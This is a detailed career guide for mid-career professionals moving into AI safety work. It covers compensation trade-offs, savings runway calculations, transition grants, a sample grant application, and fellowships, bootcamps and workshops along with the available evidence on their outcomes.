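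Pensions can favor the public sector. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, or £17,851 a year at Level 5, while many private employers contribute a much smaller percentage. But the institute makes no pension contribution on the technical allowance, and its advertisements have been confusing about this. An earlier one lists a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of base salary and allowance combined. Applying the rate to base salary alone gives only about £12,300. An applicant should get the figure in writing before comparing offers.

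In the US, leaving a job can also mean losing health insurance. A former employee can usually stay on the old plan for up to 18 months but has to pay the full premium, which for a family can be around $2,000 a month. Someone who can join a partner's plan avoids most of this cost.

Job security also has value that a salary comparison leaves out. A tenured professor who resigns gives up a job that could have lasted until retirement. A cyber expert job advertised by NIST is an appointment that the agency may extend up to four years. It may require a one-year trial period, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest. Nonprofit budgets can also fall quickly. Redwood Research's spending dropped from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024, and several of its technical staff left during 2023.

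Relocation can cancel out a raise. METR wants its technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week. It pays a moving stipend, but that does not cover years of Bay Area rent or a partner's lost income. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries but adjusts pay for location. The AI Security Institute lets some staff work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh, Cardiff and Salford, where housing is cheaper than in London.

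Immigration rules can make some jobs unavailable. METR can sponsor an H-1B work visa without entering the annual lottery because it is a nonprofit research organization, but an employee who later moves to an ordinary company may still have to enter the lottery. Anthropic sponsors visas but can't get one for every candidate. NIST's center hires only US citizens, and its cyber post also requires an existing top-secret clearance. The AI Security Institute ruled out visa sponsorship in an earlier advertisement, but said in its September one that it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

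### How long savings will last

The runway formula is:

Runway in months = savings set aside ÷ (monthly household spending − other household income)

Suppose a household has $60,000 in savings and spends $7,000 a month. If a partner brings home $4,000 a month after tax, the savings only need to cover the other $3,000 and will last 20 months. Without that income, they will last 8.6 months.

"Savings set aside" means money the household is prepared to spend, excluding retirement accounts, tax that will fall due and an emergency fund. Spending should include costs the employer used to cover. If health insurance adds $2,000 a month, the 20 months fall to 12 and the 8.6 months to 6.7. A transition grant, which pays an individual's costs during study or a job search, belongs in the formula only once a funder has confirmed it.

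A long runway that relies on a partner's income is less safe than it looks. If the partner loses their job after ten months, when $30,000 is left, the household needs $7,000 a month and the money lasts just over four more months instead of another ten.

People also need to reserve enough runway to return to their old profession. If finding a job there would take four months, someone with 8.6 months of runway has less than five months to look for AI safety work. One senior professional interviewed in 2026 spent eight months in a single hiring process.

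Rearranging the formula gives the savings needed. To pay for a year's search and a three-month reserve, the household with a working partner needs 15 × $3,000, or $45,000. The same household without other income would need $105,000.

Many households calculate only whether their savings will last through the job search, but they should run the same calculation for the new job. If a household spends $12,000 a month and the new salary brings in $10,000 after tax, it will be short $2,000 every month. Its $60,000 in savings would cover that gap for two and a half years, and it would need a raise or a smaller mortgage before then.

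### Searching while employed or resigning first

Someone who searches while employed keeps a salary, health insurance and vesting shares, and can turn down a bad offer. But they have less time and energy. At 10 hours a week, 300 hours of study and applications takes 30 weeks, while someone who has resigned could finish in under eight by working full time on it.

That difference overstates the advantage of resigning, because much of a job search is spent waiting for employers, who do not reply any faster to an applicant who has quit. Meanwhile, the applicant's savings shrink. Resigning can also weaken an applicant's position in a salary negotiation. In the US, someone on an H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or change status.

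Most hiring stages can fit around a job. METR's in-person work trials typically last about two days. FAR.AI's trials last one to two weeks, but it may find another way to test people who are not available. Both pay applicants for trials, although applicants should check that their current contract and visa allow paid outside work. British civil servants may be able to join the AI Security Institute on loan if their department agrees before they apply. The two departments also agree on the grade the official will return to.

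At least three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 left stable, well-paid jobs to try to move into AI safety while supporting families. Others put in hundreds of hours while working full-time. The interviews do not show which group did better.

For most people with dependants, it makes sense to stay employed until they have a signed offer or a confirmed place on a paid program. Government applicants should also wait until they pass their security checks, since they may lose the offer if they fail. Resigning first is more reasonable for people who have enough savings to last a long time and could easily return to their profession, or whose current job leaves no time for anything else. Unpaid leave or a four-day week can provide some of the time that resigning would, with less risk.

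### Accepting less than the employer offers

Some people ask their employer to pay them less. One example from a neighboring field is Jeff Kaufman, who works on spotting pandemics early as director of detection at SecureBio. The profile *Jeff Kaufman* (2026) reports that he and his wife, Julia Wise, donated half their income from 2009 to 2022, more than $2 million in total.

About two years after leaving Google for nonprofit work, Kaufman checked his family's finances and found they were $9,000 richer after inflation, even though his income had fallen and they were still giving half of it away. He had assumed they were drawing on savings. He asked for a pay cut of $15,000 a year, or 10%. In August 2025 he increased the cut to $135,000 a year, because his salary had gone up and his wife's employer had stopped allowing voluntary pay cuts.

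Kaufman argues that giving up salary is more efficient than donating it. On most salaries, the employee and employer each owe 7.65% in US payroll taxes, which total about $2,300 on $15,000. Neither owes these taxes on salary the employee gives up. Kaufman also asks other people to fund his organization's work, and liked the idea of contributing to it himself.

He does not want the practice to become a norm. He thinks people should be able to choose where their money goes, and the organization that can best use someone's skills may not be the one that can best use extra cash. He especially worries that junior employees and people with little savings might feel social pressure to accept a cut they cannot afford. A reader of his account added that an employer could cite one person's pay cut when refusing a colleague's raise.

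Kaufman was unusually secure financially. The $9,000 gain was 0.5% of the family's wealth, which implies that they had well over $1 million. A donation is also easier to stop than a pay cut, because someone who loses a partner's income can cancel next month's donation at once but needs their employer's agreement to get their salary back. When asking for a reduction, it helps to get written confirmation that it can be reversed. A lower salary may also reduce pension contributions and the mortgage a bank will offer.

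### Low pay as a filter

Supporters of modest pay think it attracts people who care about the work. Accepting a lower salary is a costly signal of commitment, which is hard to fake because it means giving up money. An employer that pays as much as a technology company may attract people who want a good job but have no particular interest in preventing harm from AI. That could matter in a small organization where staff make important decisions with little supervision.

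Low salaries also let nonprofits hire more people with the same donations. Leaving aside overheads, $3 million a year pays for ten people at $300,000 or twenty at $150,000. If every nonprofit raises its pay to compete for the same few senior researchers, donors spend more and the field gains no researchers.

Accepting a pay cut is an imperfect signal of commitment because the hardship it causes depends on how much money someone already has. Suppose two applicants each accept a pay cut of $100,000. One has $2 million invested and no children, and will hardly notice. The other has two children, a mortgage and a parent who needs care, and may have to sell the house. An employer that treats the two cuts as equal evidence of commitment is partly measuring wealth. It will also miss a third person, equally committed, who calculated that they couldn't afford the cut and didn't apply.

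The three interviewees who gave up good salaries while supporting families show that dependants do not always prevent a move. But interviews with people trying to enter the field cannot show how many others decided against it because of money. Low pay probably deters experienced people more often than new graduates.

The case for keeping salaries low to make donations go further has also weakened, now that funding is growing faster than the workforce. Salaries well below those at AI companies may be one reason government institutes struggle to keep staff. Higher pay can attract cloud and security engineers who already have the skills and would otherwise stay in their current jobs, though it will not quickly create the research supervisors the field lacks.

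Operations and management posts are different because some attract hundreds of applicants at current pay. One organization received 670 applications for one special projects role. It could probably fill the job at a lower salary, but only with someone who could afford to take it at that salary. A paid work trial is a better test than low pay of how much someone cares about the work, and it is not much harder for a parent with a mortgage than for someone wealthy.

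## Applying for a grant to pay for the transition

People who can't cover a career change from savings can apply for a transition grant while still employed, and resign only if a funder approves it.

### From retraining stipends to open programs

One of the earliest schemes was a small program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $150,000 in June 2018 to help technical people change careers, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, expected MIRI to pay stipends to programmers and others so they could leave their jobs and prepare for three to six months. The program was hard to find. Applicants had to email the employee who ran it, and he had met the first three recipients through MIRI's own recruiting. By an early update, two of the three had finished.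 Both had reproduced several machine learning papers, but only one had found a job in AI safety, while the other had become a data scientist.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, started a program for early-career people in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study. It later renamed the program "career development and transition funding" and explicitly opened it to people later in their careers, though it still expected a large share of the grants to go to graduate study.

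The Long-Term Future Fund also paid individuals. From 2017, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The average grant, including those to small projects, was about $42,000. The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that several other funders now offered transition grants. Grants to individuals were also among those that had caused legal complications for the Centre.

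In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge* described a planned grant for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their current career. An April version of *Career Transition Grants* limited the grants to people already in BlueDot's network, such as course participants and alumni. By November, anyone could apply, and BlueDot had awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each.

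Open Philanthropy reported a total of $6,725,013 for its own program from 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year, but did not give the number of recipients. BlueDot has awarded more than twice that yearly amount in its first year. The two funders are not fully independent, since *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, lists Coefficient among BlueDot's donors.

### How the two main programs differ

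BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* and Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* differ on almost every rule that matters to someone with a job and a family.

| | BlueDot | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $20,000 to $200,000 | No published range |
| Who can apply | Anyone with evidence of ability or recent progress, outside 23 restricted countries and territories | People at any career stage, in any country |
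| Full-time | Required, with no part-time job alongside | No general requirement |
| Degrees | Generally not funded | Funded |
| Must the grant be decisive? | No, but it must improve the transition | It must make a difference, and other support may rule an applicant out |
| Time to a decision | About two weeks | Six weeks, as a target |
| Reporting | Weekly updates, regular check-ins and a final report | Notice of other income or a change in enrollment |
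| If the recipient finds paid work | Remaining money goes back after a full-time job offer or other change | The funder may change the amount or the period |

BlueDot's full-time rule excludes a lawyer who wants to keep two days of client work a week. A professor on unpaid leave might qualify, but should ask first. BlueDot also can't send money to some countries, including India and China.

Coefficient suits people who need a degree or want to study part-time. Its examples of applicants it would consider include a management consultant exploring jobs for three months, a former senior machine learning engineer studying for six months, and a professor taking a year's sabbatical. Its condition that candidates can't find "sufficient funding" elsewhere is less clear for someone with savings, because it doesn't mention personal wealth. An applicant with a large investment account would do best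 to disclose it and explain how much the household is prepared to spend.

Neither program will match a high salary. The engineer in the earlier pay comparison received $437,000 a year in total compensation, so even BlueDot's maximum would replace less than six months of it. BlueDot treats the money as a fellowship grant and doesn't become the recipient's employer. Recipients have to work out their own taxes.

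In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot "for the next several weeks", while keeping the final decision on its own grants. The notice was still up in early July. BlueDot's November rules don't mention the arrangement, and it is unclear whether joint evaluation continues. Applicants should ask whether one form reaches both funders and, unless told that it does, fill in both.

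### Other funders, and how hard they are to find

Someone who needs less than $20,000 can apply for one of BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*. The form takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. The money can cover time and living costs as well as computing or travel. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, it has made 1,359 of these grants, totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. That amount could pay for a few weeks of unpaid leave to finish a test project, which would then be evidence for a larger application.

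EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* is the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, takes applications at any time and covers training for researchers and practitioners. But it started with only about $1 million, which would pay for about 16 career changes at BlueDot's average amount per person. EA Funds also argues that the field already has plenty of support for developing people and too little for starting organizations. An applicant with a defined project therefore probably has a better chance there than someone who wants time to explore.

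Most of the old fund's applications went to Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow. *Closing the LTFF* puts the scheme's first round at $15 million to $25 million, with more rounds roughly every three months, and individuals are eligible. Lightcone Commons' donors include Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving. Applying to both is still worthwhile because different people make the decisions, but there are fewer independent sources of money than programs.

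Manifund is a platform where donors and people with their own grant budgets choose projects to support. Longterm Wiki (2026) records a Manifund grant of $32,000 in September 2025 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, or about $10,700 a month. Everything on Manifund is public, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so a manager who posts a plan there before telling their employer they want to leave could be found out.

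Outsiders complain that the funding system is hard to navigate. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, writes that people reach most funding opportunities through insider networks, that applicants answer the same questions on five slightly different forms, and that nobody outside can tell whether a project already has enough money. He had a reason to stress these problems, because he was launching a public database to solve them, along with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. He also conceded that the database could turn funding into a popularity contest.

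AISafety.com's directory *Funding* listed 65 funders, incubators and investors in May 2026 and marked 28 as accepting applications. Some of the 28 had deadlines that had already passed, others invested only in companies, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed three months later. Few offered to pay an individual to change career. Even people who find the right funder can wait a long time. One applicant wrote in a discussion of the *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. The fund apologized. It had put about 40% of the grants above its funding bar on hold because it was unsure how much money it would have.

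Insiders also have an advantage in some current programs. BlueDot tells applicants that its course participants, alumni and active members of the field are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. None of its grants require a course, but an experienced professional with no contacts in the field may find a short one worth taking just to improve their chances.

### A sample application

Joan, an invented applicant, is 44, has audited insurance companies for 18 years and manages a team of nine. She wants to find out whether an auditor could tell if an AI company is following its safety policy, and she asks BlueDot for six months of funding. The application form takes about 45 minutes, but she spends several evenings preparing the material for it.

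*Evidence of progress.* BlueDot looks for recent action, so Joan begins with her work from the past four months rather than her job title. She compared three AI companies' published safety policies with the evidence each has released, then wrote a six-page memo listing the promises that outsiders can't currently check. She sent it to two people who evaluate AI models, and one of them corrected a section and now uses the rest as a checklist. Joan links to the memo and adds one case from her career, in which her team discovered that a fraud check had never run, although managers had signed it off for three years.

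*How it would reduce risk.* AI companies use their own policies to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. If a company skipped a required test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, people outside the company might not notice. A workable audit would make a skipped test harder to hide. Joan admits that her biggest uncertainty is whether any company would show an auditor the records she needs.

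The grant would let her work full-time for six months, or about 1,000 hours. At 10 hours a week alongside her job, the same work would take two years. She doesn't pretend that she would give up without the grant, since BlueDot doesn't require applicants to show that.

*Plan and milestones.* In the April version of its guidance, BlueDot warned applicants against "six months alone with a laptop". Joan therefore plans to produce something every two months for other people to judge, and decides in advance what she will do if it goes badly.

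| By the end of | Joan will have | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | An audit plan for one published safety policy, reviewed by three people who test AI models | If two of the three think it adds nothing to existing tests, she drops it and looks at how companies record safety incidents |
| Month 4 | A trial audit at one small AI developer | She carries out the audit on public documents and starts applying for compliance jobs at AI companies |
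| Month 6 | A published report, and either a job offer or a paid contract for a second audit | She goes back to insurance auditing and publishes what she learned |

The last row describes what would count as failure. Many applicants leave this out, perhaps because they fear looking less committed. But BlueDot looks for people who notice when an approach isn't working, and a funder has no way to check a plan that can't fail. Even if Joan misses her career goal, she can still produce a report that the next auditor can use.

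*Budget.* Joan asks for $63,000:

- $36,000 for living costs that her partner's salary doesn't cover, at $6,000 a month
- $12,000 for health insurance
- $10,000 set aside for tax, based on an accountant's estimate
- $3,500 for two trips to meet reviewers and the company
- $1,500 for access to AI models

This comes to $10,500 a month, close to the Manifund grant. It doesn't include a reserve for finding another insurance job, which she will pay for from savings.

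If Joan starts a job after four months, she will have to return the remaining money, probably around $21,000. Before signing the grant agreement, she should ask what happens if she accepts an offer in month four but can't start until month seven. This could easily happen with a government job that requires security checks.

Joan could send a much shorter version of the same plan to Coefficient Giving, which allows 250 words for the proposal, 250 for a personal statement and half a page for the budget. It also asks for academic transcripts, and hers are more than twenty years old. If Coefficient funds her, she will have to report any money from BlueDot, and Coefficient may reduce its grant.

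### What happened to people who received grants

Coefficient features four past recipients, all of whom now work on AI safety or related risks.

Alexandra Souly worked on cloud automation as a software engineer at Microsoft. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation. She then interned at CHAI, where she worked on a widely used test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safety rules. After that, she joined the UK AI Security Institute.

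Bryce Cai studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a computational biology startup in 2021. He received a grant to support him for three to six months and planned to work through introductory AI safety projects, but changed his plan when SecureBio offered him an internship. The internship led to a full-time job there, testing whether AI agents can use biological design tools. Cai estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

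Robi Rahman received a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while he was finishing a master's degree in data science at Harvard. He was moving from chemical engineering after three years of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. He later worked at Epoch AI and is now at MIRI.

Cecil Abungu had focused on constitutional law. His first grant, in early 2020, paid for him to spend a year at two research groups learning about AI governance. A second, in late 2021, supported a PhD at Cambridge. He told Coefficient that without the second grant, he would probably have had to take other work to pay for the PhD.

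None of the four profiles describes someone who spent eight or more years in an earlier profession. Rahman's three years is the only stated length, though Cai's startup was about two years old when he began to reconsider his career. The consultant and professor whom Coefficient would welcome are hypothetical applicants.

The profiles are also a poor guide to BlueDot's program. Souly and Abungu used grants for degrees, which BlueDot generally won't fund, and Rahman studied part-time, which it doesn't allow. Only Cai's grant clearly resembles the kind BlueDot makes.

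Coefficient chose these four because they did well, so their cases can't show how often its grants succeed. The $6.7 million it awarded from 2022 to 2024 would cover about 107 grants of BlueDot's average size. The page would look the same whether 90 of those recipients had moved into the field or only these four. Even a complete list of successes would not show who would have moved without a grant, and Cai himself estimates that his grant mainly bought him time.

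A better source is Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, because it starts from everyone who received money in two rounds of grants. Sempere searched online for what each grantee had produced at least two years later and judged it against the purpose of the grant. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23, worth $803,650 in total:

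| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown cases had succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere refers to a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money (41%). He found the result disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious.

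These figures are weak evidence about career changes, because only one of the grants was for learning new skills. The others supported projects such as research, YouTube videos and a community center in Moscow. Sempere kept most of his individual judgments private to avoid hurting people, so nobody else can check them. He also discovered that some grantees with no visible results had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

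Still, he observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than those who hadn't, which is useful for experienced applicants to know. This suggests that Joan's audit has better prospects than a plan to retrain as a machine learning researcher. The pattern also favors people who can do some of the work unpaid before they apply, which is hard for someone with a demanding job and young children.

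BlueDot will soon be able to produce better evidence, because every recipient must submit a final report and BlueDot may follow up later. If it published the results of all 84 grants, including how many recipients were mid-career and how many returned to their old jobs, applicants could estimate their chances of making the transition.

Funders can accept a high failure rate more easily than applicants can. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and counts on a few big successes to justify the rest. An applicant who leaves a job for a single grant cannot spread the risk in this way.

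## Choosing among programs for experienced professionals

A grant pays for time but doesn't provide a teacher, a deadline or an introduction to anyone who is hiring. Programs can provide these, and most are free. They range from a call with an adviser to three months in Berkeley. The most selective program isn't necessarily the most useful, since a lawyer who knows nobody in the field, for example, would gain little from five weeks of training neural networks.

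### Advising and short workshops

Advising is the easiest kind of program to combine with a job. Successif offers free advising sessions and had advised more than 200 people by July 2025, with an average of about two sessions each. *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* describes a free six-week online program from High Impact Professionals for experienced people who share the aims of effective altruism. Participants draw up a career plan and start acting on it, with feedback from a facilitator and a small group. They don't have to quit their jobs in the first week, according to *Learnings from running programs for busy people*. High Impact Professionals then marks graduates' profiles in its directory for employers, though the directory lists more than 4,500 people. The program covers many causes, so a participant may be the only one in the group aiming for AI safety.

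Short workshops are mainly useful for the conversations. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim describes two days in London with FAR.AI during a career change. The talks gave a quick survey of the field, but Lim found the one-to-one meetings with researchers more useful. BlueDot's *Context Week*, an experiment that BlueDot has since ended, involved more reading and argument. Twenty-four people, some already working in the field, spent four days in Berkeley in late summer 2026 studying primary sources, debating from assigned positions and writing memos about their career options.

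### The Lateral Workshop

Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, who organized the Lateral Workshop, found that few of the professionals they spoke with lacked useful skills. More often, the professionals didn't understand the field's priorities, had no contacts in it and had little free time to fix either problem, and they struggled to judge young organizations that lack the usual marks of an established profession.

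Lifland and Brinton also noticed that in a small field, an applicant rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by others, which makes a move financially riskier. If an applicant has a 10% chance with each of ten employers, and the employers judge independently, the chance of at least one offer is 65%. If the employers all look for the same signs and agree about who has them, the chance is close to 10%.

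Employers were cautious because they usually want experienced people for jobs in which a bad hire could ruin the organization. Each employer may be right to avoid the risk of hiring an outsider, but if they all do, nobody learns which outsiders are good. Many also relied on signs that a candidate belonged to the community, which may have little to do with how well that person would do the job.

The organizers also thought the route for operations staff was missing a step. A future researcher can go from an introductory course to a bootcamp, a part-time project and then a fellowship, but the organizers' outline for operations staff goes straight from a BlueDot course to "get hired, somehow".

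The organizers scheduled the Berkeley workshop for September 11–13, 2026, and offered to pay for travel, meals and accommodation. Speakers from employers and funders would describe their daily work and their organizations' goals. Participants would meet the speakers one-to-one and in small groups, learn about salaries and transition grants, and plan their own transitions. Online sessions and check-ins would follow. Applicants needed a strong record in their current career and enough knowledge of AI safety to explain which serious risks concerned them.

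This design directly addresses the lack of context and contacts, but it does less to reduce employers' caution, because a good conversation is weak evidence that someone can run a department. The organizers' evidence that short events change careers also came mostly from young people. Brinton thinks a retreat run by university groups brought him into the field three months earlier, and Ryan Kidd, who helped build MATS, credits another event with bringing him over from Australia. Such testimonials leave out people whose careers didn't change after these events.

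In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob Brinton reports that more than 700 people applied. He and Lifland enlarged the workshop but still rejected most applicants, usually because they hadn't grasped the field's priorities. The number of applications shows wide interest among experienced people, but it is weaker evidence of how many would leave their jobs, since applying for a free weekend requires no commitment.

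There is no known count of how many participants have changed jobs since, and three months would be too soon to expect many. In a year or two, the organizers could roughly estimate the weekend's effect by comparing participants' careers with those of the strong candidates they turned away only for lack of room.

### Bootcamps and part-time projects

ARENA is a technical bootcamp at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workplace for the field. Participants spend a week on each subject, including examining the inside of a language model and testing one for dangerous abilities, and finish with a project. Applicants need good Python skills and must pass a coding test and an interview. The May–June 2026 course attracted 571 applications for about 30 places. Of the 26 people who finished, only one was working as a software engineer when they joined, while eight were doctoral students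 and another eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

Security engineers could get more from the one-week AI Security Bootcamp. It asks for at least five years of hands-on security work but no machine learning experience, and covers machine learning in reading beforehand. The curriculum for the April 2026 bootcamp in Singapore included stealing and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), designing sealed environments for AI agents, and the physical security of data centers. The organizers timed that bootcamp to overlap with a large security conference, so some participants could have combined it with a work trip.

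Part-time programs are slower but don't require leave. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week technical course for people who can't leave their jobs or families for months. SPAR participants work remotely on a mentor's research project in technical safety, policy, security or biosecurity. SPAR suggests that technical applicants first work through ARENA's curriculum and that policy applicants prepare writing samples, so it suits people who already know the basics. In summer 2026, residents in a program run by Kairos and Constellation, two AI safety training organizations, were finding mentors for SPAR projects aimed at generalists.

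LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offered 15 places in May 2026. Participants spent a few Saturdays working in small groups with a mentor on a real problem at a safety organization, such as its hiring process, and were expected to leave with a finished project. LISA calls the studio mid-career but wanted people three to eight years into their working lives, so someone with twenty years' experience may want to ask whether they qualify before applying.

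### Full-time fellowships

MATS is the largest of the well-known fellowships and is more open to experienced people than it is reputed to be. It invites policy professionals who know how government works, especially those from national security, cybersecurity or nuclear policy, and accepts technical researchers with no machine learning experience. It prefers people to come to Berkeley or London for the full 12 weeks and allows remote work only in exceptional cases. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get another 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. MATS also provides free housing, though this is worth less to someone still paying a mortgage at home.

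MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on December 17, 2026. It asks for written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who advance on the main technical track may have to complete three to five hours of coding, followed by interviews and work tests set by the mentors.

An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data found about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of about 5%. It wasn't published on MATS's own website, so its details need some caution. Research skill made up half of the score on the technical track, and MATS multiplied that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the project, so a scientist with a perfect research record in a distant field would lose 20 points out of 100. The analysis also found that a coding test used for several cohorts predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated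 them. A low score on such a test is therefore not conclusive evidence that an experienced applicant can't do the work.

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London and pays senior fellows £8,000 instead of the usual £6,000. Constellation's Astra fellowship now accepts some founders. The Horizon Institute's programs are for people who want to work on AI policy. An established scientist may prefer the new MATS Residency, which supports a research agenda for 6 to 24 months.

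Experienced generalists have fewer full-time options. Kairos and Constellation run Generator, a three-month residency for generalists, but they designed it for ambitious junior people who lack a way to gain experience.

| Program | Time | Money | Possible with a job? | What participants leave with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successif | A few calls | Free | Yes | Advice and a plan |
| High Impact Professionals | Six weeks, online | Free | Yes | A plan and a marked directory profile |
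| Lateral Workshop | Three days | Free, including travel | Yes | Context and contacts |
| Saturday Studio | A few Saturdays | No fee listed | Yes | A finished project |
| SPAR | Part-time, remote | No travel costs | Yes | A research project and a mentor |
| AISB | Seven days, plus reading | Free, but most pay for travel | With a week's leave | Skills in securing AI systems |
| ARENA | Four or five weeks | Free, including housing | With a month's leave | Machine learning skills and contacts |
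| MATS | Twelve weeks | Pays $6,400 a month, plus housing | Only with long leave | Research, a mentor and contacts |

### Should experienced people have their own route?

Because fellowships require established professionals to give up so much, some people propose a separate route in which organizers approach candidates first. A successful litigator who has never thought about AI risk, for example, won't look for a transition grant. Organizers would choose people by their record, invite them to a short workshop, and help those who find it persuasive apply for grants. They would then match them with a cofounder or advisers who know the field.

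The closest trial so far is Praxis, a weekend in Berkeley in August 2026. Kairos and Constellation describe a plan for Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn to bring together 40 of the best competitive debaters of the past two decades, including 20 national champions, to hear speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The organizers chose participants from competition results rather than applications. Afterward, they helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programs. There is no known count of how many changed careers.

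Praxis was more a test of direct recruitment than of recruiting experienced professionals. The champions won their titles between 2009 and 2026, so some had probably never held a full-time job. Debaters are also unusually easy to find, because competitions rank them publicly. Mathematicians and security researchers have similar public records, but there is no public ranking for skills such as keeping a failing hospital department running.

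Critics reply that difficulty selects for committed people, and that organizers can't judge commitment before a workshop. One skeptic worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. Supporters answer that leaving a good career is already a demanding test, and that people who aren't convinced will stay in their current careers.

Giving up a partnership at a law firm to work on AI safety is evidence of commitment. Grants and introductions make such a move less risky, but they also weaken that evidence. Organizers therefore can't remove all the difficulty and still use it to select people, but they can choose which difficulties to keep. Finishing a project over several Saturdays, for example, shows that someone will do unglamorous, unpaid work. Even supporters of direct recruitment concede that it doesn't help people who need remote work or a higher salary.

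The two sides also disagree about what a workshop should teach. Supporters of direct recruitment would leave out the field's internal disputes at first, because participants who go home enthusiastic will read about them later. Critics doubt that most people can learn, without help, to see the problem as someone else does. The critics' approach seems better for someone with a pension and a team to leave behind, because that person needs to hear the strongest objections before resigning.

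### What happened to people who took part

An experienced applicant would want to know how many people with similar careers moved into AI safety because of a program, but no figure in this table measures that.

| Participants | Result | When measured | Share who were experienced | Estimate of what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Impact Professionals, first seven rounds (359 people) | 79 moved into "high-impact" careers in any cause | Not stated | All, by the entry rules | None for these 79 |
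| ARENA, January 2026 (29 people) | 4 were in hiring processes | Last day | Not stated; 7 had a year or more in software | 9.4 weeks to learn the material alone |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 (26 people) | 6 had jobs and 6 more were in hiring processes | Last day | Not stated; 4 had over a year in software | 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone |
| MATS alumni from before 2026 (total not stated) | 75% work in AI safety or security | About one to four years later | Not stated | None |
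| Nine fellowships (647 LinkedIn profiles) | About 80% work in AI safety | Varies | Not stated | None |

ARENA's reports show why a placement rate can mislead. Six of the 26 people who finished in June had full-time safety jobs that would start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Counting them as placements would give a rate of 23%, about the same as High Impact Professionals' 22%. Six others were still in hiring processes, and two of them credited their time at ARENA and LISA for the opportunity. In the January cohort, one of the four people still in hiring processes did the same. The January report describes many participants as mid-career software engineers, although the vast majority were between their mid-twenties and early thirties.

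ARENA's participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them almost ten weeks, about five weeks longer than the course. They were guessing just after a course they had enjoyed, and some might not have finished alone. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

High Impact Professionals has the only sizable group made up entirely of experienced people. But the 79 who changed careers include people who founded charities or joined a malaria organization, and nobody has published how many went into AI safety. High Impact Professionals estimated its counterfactual impact for 2025 at $2.5 million, but that total combines career changes with donation pledges, so it can't be used to estimate one participant's chance of changing careers. To its credit, the organization removed some career changes from its earlier counts after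 they fell through.

MATS's current figure of 75% is slightly below the "about 80%" it gave in an earlier call for applications. In a 2024 survey, 78% of the alumni who replied were doing alignment work, but only 46% replied. Depending on what the others were doing, the true share could have been from 36% to 90%. A program that accepts about one applicant in twenty will also pick many people who would have found a job in the field without it.

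For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay compiled the 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and Pivotal. He calls the 80% figure directional because he judged by eye who worked in AI safety. The profiles also include some current fellows and leave out anyone who never mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. About 30 people had taken jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies, which an applicant worried about speeding up AI might not consider a success.

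Successif's account of its 400 sessions gives no placement rate. No results are known for AISB, Context Week or the Saturday Studio.

### Choosing by what is missing

Because there is little evidence about which program works best, applicants can start by identifying what is stopping them. Those who lack context can get it most easily from an introductory course and a few reports from the organizations that interest them. A workshop is more useful afterward, when they will have better questions to ask.

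A bootcamp makes sense if several job advertisements require the same technical skill and the applicant doesn't have it. Engineers moving into research could consider ARENA, or TARA if they can't take a month off. AISB is the better choice for a security specialist. A manager applying for operations jobs probably needs none of these programs.

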